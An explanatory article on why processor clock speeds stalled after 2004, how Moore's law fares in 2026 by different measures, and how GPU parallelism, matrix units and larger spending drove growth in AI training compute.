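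A gate delay is the time one simple logic circuit takes to respond. Suppose it is 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and an instruction takes 120 gate delays of work. If the processor divides that work into stages, each stage needs another 3 gate delays to store its result for the next one.

| Stages | Gate delays per cycle | Clock speed | Time for one instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 0.8 GHz | 2.5 nanoseconds |
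| 10 | 15 | 3.3 GHz | 3.0 nanoseconds |
| 30 | 7 | 7.1 GHz | 4.2 nanoseconds |

The 30-stage version's clock is nine times as fast as the 2-stage version's, but each instruction takes longer to complete. The processor benefits only if it can keep the pipeline full, finishing one instruction every cycle. Programs often make this hard. An instruction that needs a result still in the pipeline has to wait, and when the processor guesses wrongly which instructions come next, it has to discard the ones it has started. Both problems get worse with more stages. The Pentium 4 made the same tradeoff, so it beat the Pentium Pro by much more in clock speed than in delay.

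Processor pipelines became much longer. Intel's 80386 of the mid-1980s had two stages, according to *CPU DB*, and the 2004 version of the Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, had more than 30. The National Research Council measures the clock cycle in standard gate delays, which removes the effect of faster transistors. By this measure, the cycle shrank from 60–90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 by 2003 and 2004.

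The 2019 retrospective puts more weight on faster transistors. It finds that clock speeds rose 1.8-fold every two years in the late 1990s, and attributes this to transistor gates shortening unusually fast, which nearly halved switching delays. That can be true of those years without contradicting Horowitz and colleagues. Over the longer period, the number of gate delays in a cycle fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, whereas it would have stayed constant if faster transistors had been the whole explanation.

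This extra speed produced more heat. Dennard's rule allows clock speed to rise only 1.4-fold per generation, so doubling it increases power per area by a factor of 1.4 each time. Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. They attribute this mainly to deeper pipelines and other performance improvements, since voltage fell roughly as Dennard's rule required for much of that time. The National Research Council quotes a comparison of two Intel designs that removes the effect of better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 but used 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times as much energy.

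Designers had kept raising clock speeds partly because the other way to speed up a single processor, finding instructions in the program that it could run at the same time, took a lot of extra circuitry for a modest gain. Faster clocks were also easy to advertise.

### Where the speed came from

*CPU DB*, a Stanford study, tried to separate the contribution of better transistors from that of better design. It collected clock speeds, voltages, areas and benchmark scores for processors from 17 manufacturers, then used published gate delays to estimate how fast each design would have run if all of them had been built with the same technology.

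They found that transistors and design had contributed almost equally to the growth in performance. If clock speeds had followed gate speed alone, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz. Shorter pipeline stages and faster circuit designs accounted for most of the difference between that and the 3 or 4 GHz of real chips. After correcting for manufacturing, design and software together had improved performance about a hundredfold since the 80386.

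Some of that hundredfold gain came from better compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions. Compiler improvements raised scores on one benchmark 18-fold on an unchanged type of processor. Many recent "single-core" scores may also include work done by other cores, because the testers left automatic parallelisation switched on. The 500-megahertz figure is more reliable, since it depends only on clock speeds and gate delays.

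The study also traces the growth in heat between the 80386 and the Pentium 4. Feature size shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold, so by the power equation, power density should have risen about 200-fold. It rose only about 32-fold because designers had found ways to save energy, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. By the time of the study, these savings had stopped growing.

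In the mid-2000s, power density peaked at about 100 watts per square centimetre. The 2019 retrospective compares this with the filament of a household light bulb, which gives off about 70 watts per square centimetre. The National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, and cooling a chip near that limit takes massive metal heat sinks and fans.

### Intel changes course

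Intel had reached this limit by May 2004, when it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, and a related server chip called Jayhawk, and moved its engineers to dual-core processors. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on “dual core”* (2004) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "It's kind of a matter of reprioritizing our resources".

R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked Tejas's cancellation to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips in the new 90-nanometre process. Intel told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had played no part and that bringing forward the dual-core chips made more business sense. The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because a chip that uses even more power than Prescott is a weak product, and that alone would make the dual-core design better business. Intel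 also acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. The same article quotes Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, where Dennard had worked out his rule, as saying that "classical scaling is dead".

In September, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, spoke of "the emergence of pervasive parallelism" in a speech (Intel, *Keynote Transcript*). A month later Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4, first promised for the end of 2004 and then postponed to 2005. The Pentium 4 would stay at 3.8 GHz and get more on-chip memory instead. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* reported that Intel had spent years telling customers they needed ever higher clock speeds. Intel's spokesman, Bill Kircos, agreed that dropping the 4 GHz chip was the "exclamation point" on the shift,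 which he said had been under way for two or three years.

The Register still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006, but in 2010 Intel's Core i7 had a slower clock than the Pentium 4 of 2004.

### Clock speeds since 2004

Transistors were still getting faster when clock speeds stalled, and *CPU DB* shows gate delays falling after 2000. But designers had gone back to shorter pipelines that do more work in each cycle, because these use less energy per instruction. For several years, faster transistors mostly made up for the extra work per cycle, so clock speeds stayed nearly flat. Single-core performance kept improving, though more slowly than before.

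Wires are a second obstacle to faster clocks. When every dimension of a wire shrinks by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance falls by 1.4, but its resistance rises by 1.4 because its cross-section halves while its length falls by only 1.4. The time a signal takes to charge the wire depends on the product of resistance and capacitance, so it stays the same. Because transistors switch 1.4 times as fast, the wire delay takes up a growing share of the clock cycle. Dennard and colleagues described this in 1974, and the 2019 retrospective lists it as a further limit on clock speed after power.

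Neither obstacle makes a faster clock impossible. In their 2006 paper, Dennard and colleagues projected that a modest cut in voltage would let designers fit four times as many processors on a chip after two generations, each about 32% faster, without using more power. Ideal scaling would have doubled the speed. According to the National Research Council, the industry's 2009 roadmap also projected some growth in clock speeds, at most a doubling every decade.

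| Year | Processor | Top clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 0.00074 GHz |
| 1979 | Intel 8088 | 0.005 GHz |
| 1982 | Intel 80286 | 0.0125 GHz |
| 1997 | Intel Pentium Pro | 0.2 GHz |
| 2001 | Intel Pentium 4 | 1.5 GHz |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 | Intel Core i7 | 3.3 GHz |
| 2027 (expected) | Intel Core Ultra 9 4970K | 5.5 GHz |

Top clock speeds in 2026 are still roughly 4 to 6 GHz, where they have been since the mid-2000s. The upper figures are boost speeds, which a processor reaches only while its power and temperature stay within limits, often when most of its cores are idle. Even 6 GHz is only 1.6 times the speed of the 2004 Pentium 4. If clock speeds had kept doubling every 2.6 years, they would now be about 1,300 GHz.

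Intel's next desktop chips, code-named Nova Lake, will not change this much. The company said on 1 December 2026 that they were "arriving soon" (Roach, 2026, *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4*). According to Olšan, in *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly*, there had been long and feverish debate about how far their new 2-nanometre process would raise clock speeds. Leaked specifications give 5.5 GHz for the fastest of the models listed, and between 22 and 28 cores for each chip (Haslam, 2026, *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed*).

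## Does Moore's law still hold in 2026?

Moore's law still roughly holds for the largest processors, whose transistor counts have kept doubling about every two years. Transistor density is growing much more slowly. During the 2010s, the cost of a transistor, the subject of Moore's original article, stopped falling at anything like its earlier rate.

### Transistors per chip

Transistor counts doubled every 2.03 years on average between Intel's 4004 in 1971, which had 2,300, and NVIDIA's Rubin in 2026, which has 336 billion. Doubling exactly every two years would have given about 437 billion. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives the same doubling time for 1971 to 2021. The blog Shape of Code fitted a line to Wikipedia's list of processors since 1970 and also got a doubling time of two years.

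Jonathan Koomey (2026), who studies the energy use of computing, disagrees in *What's next for computing?*: "Moore's law is definitely slowing, and we have the data". He plotted the average transistor count of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in computers, for each year from 1975 to 2025. The line he fitted through the whole period rises more slowly than a doubling every two years.

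The numbers come from a database that Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began about five years ago and later merged with work by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. MIT released the database, which covers GPUs as well as CPUs, on 17 November 2026, according to *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026). Neither announcement includes a doubling time in its text.

The two results can both be right, because they measure different things. Our World in Data's series uses only the processor with the most transistors from each year, according to its data page. Koomey used the geometric mean, which multiplies the counts of n chips and takes the nth root. Suppose the only two processors released in one year have 1 billion and 4 billion transistors, and the only two released two years later have 1 billion and 8 billion. The highest count has doubled, but the geometric mean has risen only from 2 billion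 to 2.8 billion. An average therefore falls behind Moore's law if companies keep selling small, cheap chips, even when the biggest chips keep up.

A single line fitted to fifty years of data also can't show when growth slowed, only that it averaged less than Moore's rate. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), from a site that runs statistical tests automatically, looked for a change of pace in Wikipedia's list. The doubling time was 2.12 years overall, rising from 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data to 2.44 in the later half. Chips in the later half vary so much that this difference could easily be chance. Over fifty years, though, even small differences in doubling time add up. Doubling every 2 years multiplies the count by 34 million, while doubling every 2.12 years multiplies it by about 13 million.

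Recent CPU data are also incomplete. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes with its seventh generation of Core processors (*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, 2019), so averages for later years probably give more weight to other companies' products.

### Several dies in one package

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the round slice on which manufacturers print many chips. The machines that print the most advanced chips can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one go. NVIDIA's largest dies are already close to that size, so in 2024 the company began to put two in one package, connected by a fast link.

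| NVIDIA processor | Year | Large dies | Transistors in the package | Transistors per die | Transistors per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 15.3 billion | 15.3 billion | 25 million |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 54 billion | 54 billion | 66 million |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion | 98 million |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 104 billion | about 120 million |
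| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 billion | up to 168 billion | about 200 million |

The last two densities assume that each die fills the full 858 square millimetres. Over these ten years, the count per package doubled every 2.2 years, the count per die every 2.9 years, and density about every 3.4 years.

Splitting a processor into several dies also saves money because a single defect can ruin a whole chip, as Moore pointed out in 1965. If a wafer has one defect per 10 square centimetres, scattered at random, about 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies will have no defect, compared with 82% of 200-square-millimetre dies. A company that tests the small dies first and packages only the good ones, four to a processor, needs about 980 square millimetres of silicon for each working processor, compared with 1,780 if it uses the large die. The savings have to cover the cost of the package and of the links between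 dies, which are slower and use more energy than wires within a die.

Companies also stack silicon vertically. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip's package, is a stack of memory dies on top of a base die. In the latest version, HBM4, the base die is made with an advanced process meant for processors, and SemiAnalysis reports that this let Samsung raise speed and cut power use. Flash memory has even more layers, with hundreds of layers of cells in each die. One Micron product from 2022 has 16 such dies and 5.3 trillion transistors. Processors are harder to stack because they produce far more heat than memory, and two layers give off twice as much heat as one from the same area.

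Whether a package counts as one chip makes a large difference to the result. One reason to count it is that programs can use Rubin as a single processor, and customers have to buy the whole package. But the unit is hard to define. NVIDIA's count of 336 billion transistors excludes the memory in the same package, which holds 288 gigabytes and so has at least 2.3 trillion more transistors, one for each bit. Cerebras, another maker of AI chips, avoids the problem by making its processor from a whole, uncut wafer. Its 2024 processor has 4 trillion transistors on one piece of silicon the size of a dinner plate, so it is far ahead of Moore's law by a strict count of transistors per chip.

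The number of transistors per package is a sensible measure of how much one processor can do, but a poor measure of progress in manufacturing, because adding a second die doubles the number even if manufacturing hasn't improved. The second die also adds to the price and the power bill. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that performance gains in GPUs have generally come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike those in CPUs during the heyday of Moore's law.

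### Transistors per square millimetre

Some economists have observed transistor counts growing even faster than Moore's law. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) calls this an illusion created by packages with several dies and by slightly larger dies, and argues for using density instead. The 4004 had about 190 transistors per square millimetre. Rubin has about a million times as many per square millimetre, which is 20 doublings in 55 years, or one every 2.75 years. The other seven doublings of the transistor count came from area, which grew from 12 square millimetres for the 4004 to about 1,700 for Rubin's two large dies combined.

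The newest manufacturing processes offer much smaller gains. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's processors, says that its 2-nanometre process, in volume production since late 2025, fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than its 3-nanometre process. It says a variant called A16 will add another 7% to 10%, and that A14, due in 2028, will fit about 20% more than the 2-nanometre process. At 20% every two years, density would take nearly eight years to double, and at 15% every three years it would take about fifteen. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, so NVIDIA's figures do not yet reflect this slowdown.

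Memory cells are one cause. Most of the transistors in a modern processor are in its caches, small and fast memories that repeat the same six-transistor cell millions of times. TSMC's smallest cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre process of 2020 and exactly the same in the main version of its 3-nanometre process. The 2-nanometre process improved memory density by only about a tenth. If memory takes up a share m of a chip's area and does not shrink, while everything else becomes s times as dense, then

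density gain = 1 / (m + (1 − m)/s)

Amdahl's law applies here with area in place of time. TSMC said that logic, the circuits that calculate, became 1.6 times denser between its 5- and 3-nanometre processes. On a chip with half its area in memory, this raises overall density by a factor of only 1.23 if the memory stays the same size. However small the logic becomes, the density of such a chip cannot double until the memory shrinks too.

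The names of the processes suggest much faster progress. Until the 1990s, a name such as "500 nanometres" roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate or the width of the finest lines. Since then, manufacturers have mostly kept multiplying the name by about 0.7 for each generation, which would double density if lengths really shrank that much. They have done so even when the improvement came from a change in the transistor's shape, or when density rose by much less than a factor of two. No part of the transistor in a "2-nanometre" process is designed to measure 2 nanometres. The industry's 2021 roadmap expected neighbouring gates in such a process to be 45 nanometres apart, and the closest wires 20 nanometres apart.

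The naming pattern continues in the roadmap of imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with the big manufacturers. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes the May 2026 version, which runs from N2 (2 nanometres) in 2026 to A2 (2 ångströms, or 0.2 nanometres) around 2041. If the names were real lengths, transistor density would rise a hundredfold in those fifteen years.

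Imec expects the main source of density gains to change. Engineers build logic out of standard cells, small ready-made circuits whose width depends on the distance between gates and whose height depends on how many wires run across them. According to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), the distance between gates will be close to its practical minimum after the A10 generation, around 2030. Further gains will then have to come increasingly from shorter cells.

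The main way to shorten them is to stack transistors. Ordinary logic places two complementary types of transistor side by side, while a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* places the switch at the A7 generation. Until then, manufacturers would keep using today's nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps around thin horizontal sheets of silicon. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, also reports that CFETs would become viable at 0.7 nanometres. CFETs are not yet in mass production, so the part of the roadmap beyond 2030 is a research plan and a much weaker guide than TSMC's figures. Manufacturers may also feel less pressure to keep to it, since Wccftech argues that combining several dies in a package has made moving to each new process less urgent.

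### Cost per transistor

Judged by the lowest cost per component, the criterion in Moore's 1965 article, the law may have ended long ago. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies to argue that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation, and has risen since. Constantin puts the cost of 3-nanometre transistors at $2.16, a level last seen around 2005, but does not say how many transistors that buys.

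Another estimate puts the end of the decline later. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology modelled the cost of making a chip with a fixed number of transistors. The cost fell from about $450 at 28 nanometres to $233 at 7 nanometres, then rose slightly to $238 at 5 nanometres. These figures are also estimates, because manufacturers keep their prices confidential, and the two sources may treat yields and equipment costs differently. Even in the more favourable estimate, the cost only halved in the seven years or so between the 28- and 7-nanometre generations, whereas at Moore's pace it would have fallen to less than a tenth.

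The decline in cost per transistor is unlikely to resume because density gains are small. If a new process fits 15% more transistors on a wafer, each transistor gets cheaper only if the price of a finished wafer rises by less than 15%. If the wafer price rose by 50%, each transistor would cost about 30% more. *CMOS goes 3D* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that costs are rising, while the gains in speed and power from each new process have been shrinking for over a decade.

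When the cost per transistor fell by half every two years, a chip with twice as many transistors cost about the same as its predecessor. If the cost per transistor stays constant, doubling the number of transistors doubles the cost of the chip, so transistor counts can keep growing only as long as customers pay more. AI companies have been willing to pay more. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an analysis in MIT Technology Review, says that six of the largest data centre operators will spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

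### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared Moore's law dead when asked about the high prices of the company's new graphics cards. He meant that chips no longer delivered twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. Days later, Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said the law was alive and well. He was counting transistors per package, and expected that number to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030.

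Both had a commercial interest in their answer. NVIDIA designs chips and wanted customers to accept higher prices, and Intel was spending heavily on factories and wanted investors to believe that manufacturing would keep improving. Gelsinger's target is also slower than Moore's law, since a tenfold increase in eight years is one doubling every 2.4 years. At the end of 2023, he acknowledged that doubling was actually taking closer to three years.

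Much of the wider disagreement also comes from the choice of measure.

| Source | Verdict | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | Holds | Transistors on each year's largest processor |
| Gelsinger | Alive in 2022, slower in 2023 | Transistors per package |
| Koomey | Slowing | Average transistors per CPU |
| Zhang | Faltering | Transistors per unit of area |
| Constantin | Stalled since 2011 | Cost per transistor |
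| Huang | Dead | Performance for a given price |

Chip researchers are divided as well. A slide in Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* is headed "Number of Transistors in Chips Continue to Follow Moore's Law". *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of semiconductors a few atoms thick, says that the law no longer governs how transistors shrink, but still uses it to measure progress in its own field. The first processor made from these materials had 115 transistors in 2017, so the law would predict 1,840 by 2025.

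The 18-month figure Huang uses came from David House, not Moore. But price was part of Moore's law from the beginning, so Huang's complaint is closer to the 1965 article than Gelsinger's defence is. Gelsinger's measure is closer to the 1975 version, in which Moore plotted the most complex chips available, although Moore counted components on a single piece of silicon.

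## How do more transistors add computing power if the clock does not get faster?

Extra transistors add computing power when designers use them to build more arithmetic units that work at the same time. NVIDIA's best datacentre GPU of 2025 can do about 6,500 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as its best of 2007, although its clock is only about 1.4 times as fast. AI companies have also bought more chips and run them for longer, and this has added more to the computing used for large AI models than better chips have.

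### Why slow units save energy

When the clock speed is halved, the transistors have twice as long to switch, so they can work at a lower voltage. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so if 70% of the original voltage is enough, each operation takes 0.7², or 49%, of the energy. Two cores at half speed then do as much work per second as one core at full speed, for about half the power. Without the lower voltage, halving the clock speed would save no energy per operation, because the circuit would use half the power for twice as long.

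| | One fast core | Two slow cores | Four slow cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1.0 V | 0.7 V | 0.7 V |
| Clock speed | 4 GHz | 2 GHz | 2 GHz |
| One-cycle operations per second | 4 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Switching power | 100 W | 49 W | 98 W |
| Time for one operation | 0.25 nanoseconds | 0.5 nanoseconds | 0.5 nanoseconds |

Four cores running at half the speed of one fast core have twice its throughput for the same power. They need four times as many transistors, which Moore's law supplies, and each operation takes twice as long.

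Real savings are smaller, partly because transistors also leak. Suppose the fast core leaks another 30 watts, for a total of 130. If the leakage current of each core stays the same, two slow cores leak 2 × 0.7 × 30, or 42 watts, and use 91 watts in all. The saving is then 30% instead of about half. Parallel units also need extra circuits to distribute inputs and collect results. Horowitz and colleagues describe this overhead as generally modest. They say the limit is more often the amount of parallel work in a program, because a partly filled block of units uses more energy per operation.

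Slowing a chip to save energy also works less well each time a designer repeats it. As the supply voltage approaches the threshold voltage, transistors slow down sharply and little energy is left to save. For a 90-nanometre circuit, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small gain in speed takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts, so slowing the circuit slightly saves far more energy at the higher voltage.

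### Cores, GPUs and matrix units

The most direct way to use extra transistors is to put several complete cores on a chip. Each core needs its own circuits to fetch instructions, decode them and predict which ones come next. These circuits take up space and use energy but do no arithmetic.

GPUs use a much smaller share of their transistors for control. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has 132 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with 128 simple units for 32-bit arithmetic, for a total of 16,896. Within a block, a control circuit issues one instruction to a group of 32 threads (separate sequences of work), and the units carry it out on 32 different pieces of data. This works well for graphics, the original purpose of these chips, because a program can apply the same calculation to every pixel. Programs with many branches run less efficiently. If half of a group needs to add and the other half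 needs to multiply, the hardware does the additions and multiplications in turn, and half of the group is idle at each step.

Each block also holds more threads than it can run at once. When one group of threads waits for data from memory, the block runs another, so slow memory delays the waiting threads but does not necessarily reduce throughput.

Having thousands of identical units also helps manufacturers cope with the defects that worried Moore in 1965. The full design of the H100's chip has 18,432 units for 32-bit arithmetic, about 1,500 more than the largest version on sale. As *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* explains, spare units let a manufacturer switch off the faulty ones and sell a chip that would otherwise be scrap.

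In 2017 NVIDIA added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, to its GPUs. Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU unit does one multiply-add (one multiplication and one addition) per cycle. Each of the first matrix units multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third. The result has 16 entries, and each needs four multiply-adds, so the unit did 64 per cycle.

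Much of the benefit comes from moving less data. Doing those 64 multiplications separately would mean supplying 128 input numbers, two for each. The two matrices contain only 32 numbers, and the matrix unit uses each of them four times. With 16-by-16 matrices it would use each number 16 times, so NVIDIA has made the matrices larger in later generations. The drawback is that a circuit built to multiply matrices is little use for anything else.

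Using less precise numbers also saves transistors. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit products, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, and the size of a multiplier circuit grows with the length of the numbers in a similar way. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move between chips faster. Neural networks tolerate small rounding errors, so AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and sometimes 4 bits. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput.

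### Dark silicon

Power still limits how many transistors can work at once. With voltage and clock speed fixed, power per unit of area rises about 1.4-fold each generation. A chip that was already at its cooling limit could run only about 71% of its circuits at full speed after one generation, 50% after two and 25% after four. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off. In 2011, several research groups projected that dark silicon could make up 50% to 80% of a chip by the 8-nanometre generation.

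Designers can still use the dark part of the chip. They can run all the circuits at a lower speed and voltage, or use the area for caches, where only a few memory cells switch in any one cycle. They can also add specialised circuits that switch on only when a program needs them. Horowitz and colleagues argue that specialised hardware can improve both speed and energy use because it avoids the overhead of a general-purpose circuit. Dark silicon makes specialisation more attractive because a circuit that is usually off takes up area but uses little power.

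NVIDIA has also raised the power limit. Its C870 from 2007 had a thermal design power, the amount of heat its cooling system must handle, of 171 watts. The B300 from 2025 is rated at 1,100 watts. Even so, the B300 cannot run indefinitely at the boost clock NVIDIA uses for its peak performance figures.

### How fast GPUs have improved

To measure what these changes achieved, Emanuele Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. They repeated the analysis for 18 of these GPUs, the best of each year for which they could find a price.

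| Measure | Doubling time, best GPU of each year | Doubling time, all 102 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.32 years | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | about 1.5 years | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic | about 2 years | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 2.66 years | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.68 years | 3.41 years |
| Price at launch | 3.39 years | 5.03 years |
| Thermal design power | 8.45 years | about 15 years |

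The trend in 16-bit arithmetic on the best GPUs is a rise of 68.7% a year, which compounds to about 12,000-fold over 18 years. Doubling every two years would have given 512-fold over the same period. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this growth is only a little slower than that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, at the peak of Dennard scaling.

The 12,000-fold figure comes from the fitted line, and the actual gain is smaller. The C870 performed 0.35 trillion operations per second and the B300 performs 2,250 trillion, about 6,500 times as many. That is still a doubling every 1.4 years.

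Across all GPUs with known prices, 16-bit performance per dollar rose by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years. Performance per watt improved faster, doubling every 1.57 years for the best GPUs. From the C870 to the B300, 16-bit operations per joule of energy rose about a thousandfold.

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can move to and from its memory each second, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. The C870 could do about 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, and the B300 can do about 290. A program therefore has to use each number it fetches many times or leave most of the arithmetic units idle. Multiplying large matrices allows this much reuse, but programs that reuse numbers less gain far less from a new GPU than its peak performance suggests.

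Other caveats concern the data:

- The performance figures are theoretical peaks. Constantin puts the best utilisation in real training runs at 30% to 75%.
- GPUs before 2016 had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so the study uses their 32-bit speed instead. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from the change to shorter numbers.
- Large customers negotiate their own prices, and the study found a launch price for only 68 of the 102 GPUs.
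- The power trend for the whole set is very loose. The year of release explains only 16% of the variation.

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, slower than the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT found for all GPUs. Epoch AI used data on 170 devices from several manufacturers and analysed matrix units separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because they compete for space on the same chip. Combining them better measures what a buyer of AI hardware gets, but it also counts the one-time gain from introducing matrix units as part of the trend.

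### Where one GPU's gain came from

The C870 had 128 arithmetic units running at 1.35 GHz. Each could do one multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two operations, so the chip could do 128 × 2 × 1.35 billion = 346 billion operations per second. NVIDIA publishes less detail about its recent chips, so the figures for the B300's clock and number of units are approximate.

| | C870 (2007) | B300 (2025) | Factor |
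|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.35 GHz | about 1.85 GHz | 1.4 |
| Arithmetic units | 128 | about 600 matrix units | 4.7 |
| 32-bit multiply-adds per unit per cycle | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Gain from 16-bit numbers | none | twice the 32-bit rate | 2 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.35 trillion | 2,250 trillion | about 6,500 |

The "more units" and "more work per unit" rows together account for a factor of about 2,400. The division between them is arbitrary, because a matrix unit is an array of small multipliers. The precision row understates the effect of shorter numbers, because the B300's matrix units round the inputs of their "32-bit" multiplications to 19 bits. The clock contributes little, however the gain is divided among the rows.

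The same gain can also be broken down by where the extra transistors came from. The C870's chip had 681 million transistors on about 480 square millimetres of silicon. The B300 has 208 billion on two dies, each nearly the maximum size.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors per square millimetre | about 85 | 6.4 |
| More silicon | about 3.6 | 1.8 |
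| Faster clock | about 1.4 | 0.5 |
| More arithmetic per transistor per cycle | about 16 | 4.0 |
| All together | about 6,500 | 12.7 |

On this estimate, higher density accounted for half of the doublings. The transistor count rose about 300-fold, less than the 512-fold that doubling every two years would have given, so these GPUs beat Moore's pace only because NVIDIA got more arithmetic out of each transistor. It did so by adding matrix units, using shorter numbers and giving less space to other functions. For example, the B300 has much less hardware than the 2022 H100 for 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need.

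### From one chip to a training run

The amount of computation used to train an AI model depends on the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each has grown for leading models since 2018. Because the three factors multiply, the shares in the table are based on their logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Likely range | Share of growth (rounded) |
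|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

Multiplying the three growth rates gives growth in training compute of 3.65 times a year, while Epoch AI's direct estimate is 4.17 times. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since developers do not disclose all three numbers for every model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer estimate of 5 times a year since 2020 for the leading language models.

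The chips in leading training runs have improved by 1.41 times a year, or a doubling every two years, which is the pace people associate with Moore's law. The rest of the growth came from using more chips for longer. Epoch AI's trend is slower than the MIT group's because companies keep training on a chip for some years after its release, and because the 2018 starting point leaves out the jump that came with the first matrix units. Starting in 2017 raises Epoch AI's figure to 1.6.

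Transistor density accounts for an even smaller share of the growth in training compute. Over the past ten years, density in NVIDIA's largest processors has doubled about every 3.4 years, or grown about 23% a year. If performance rises in proportion to density, that accounts for about 60% of the improvement in chips and 16% of the growth in training compute. The C870 comparison, in which density contributed half of the chip's gain, gives about 13% of the growth in training compute. Both shares are rough estimates, and they leave out an indirect effect. Smaller transistors use less energy per operation, and without that reduction companies could not have powered so many chips.

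### Money and electricity

Based on figures in *Trends in AI*, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and better performance per dollar accounts for the rest. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute.

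Such spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, a run that costs $1 billion would be followed five years later by one that costs $525 billion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build many of the data centres, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings.

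Training runs are also close to their maximum practical length. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. A developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run may be out of date when it finishes. Without longer runs, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 4.17, unless developers bought chips even faster.

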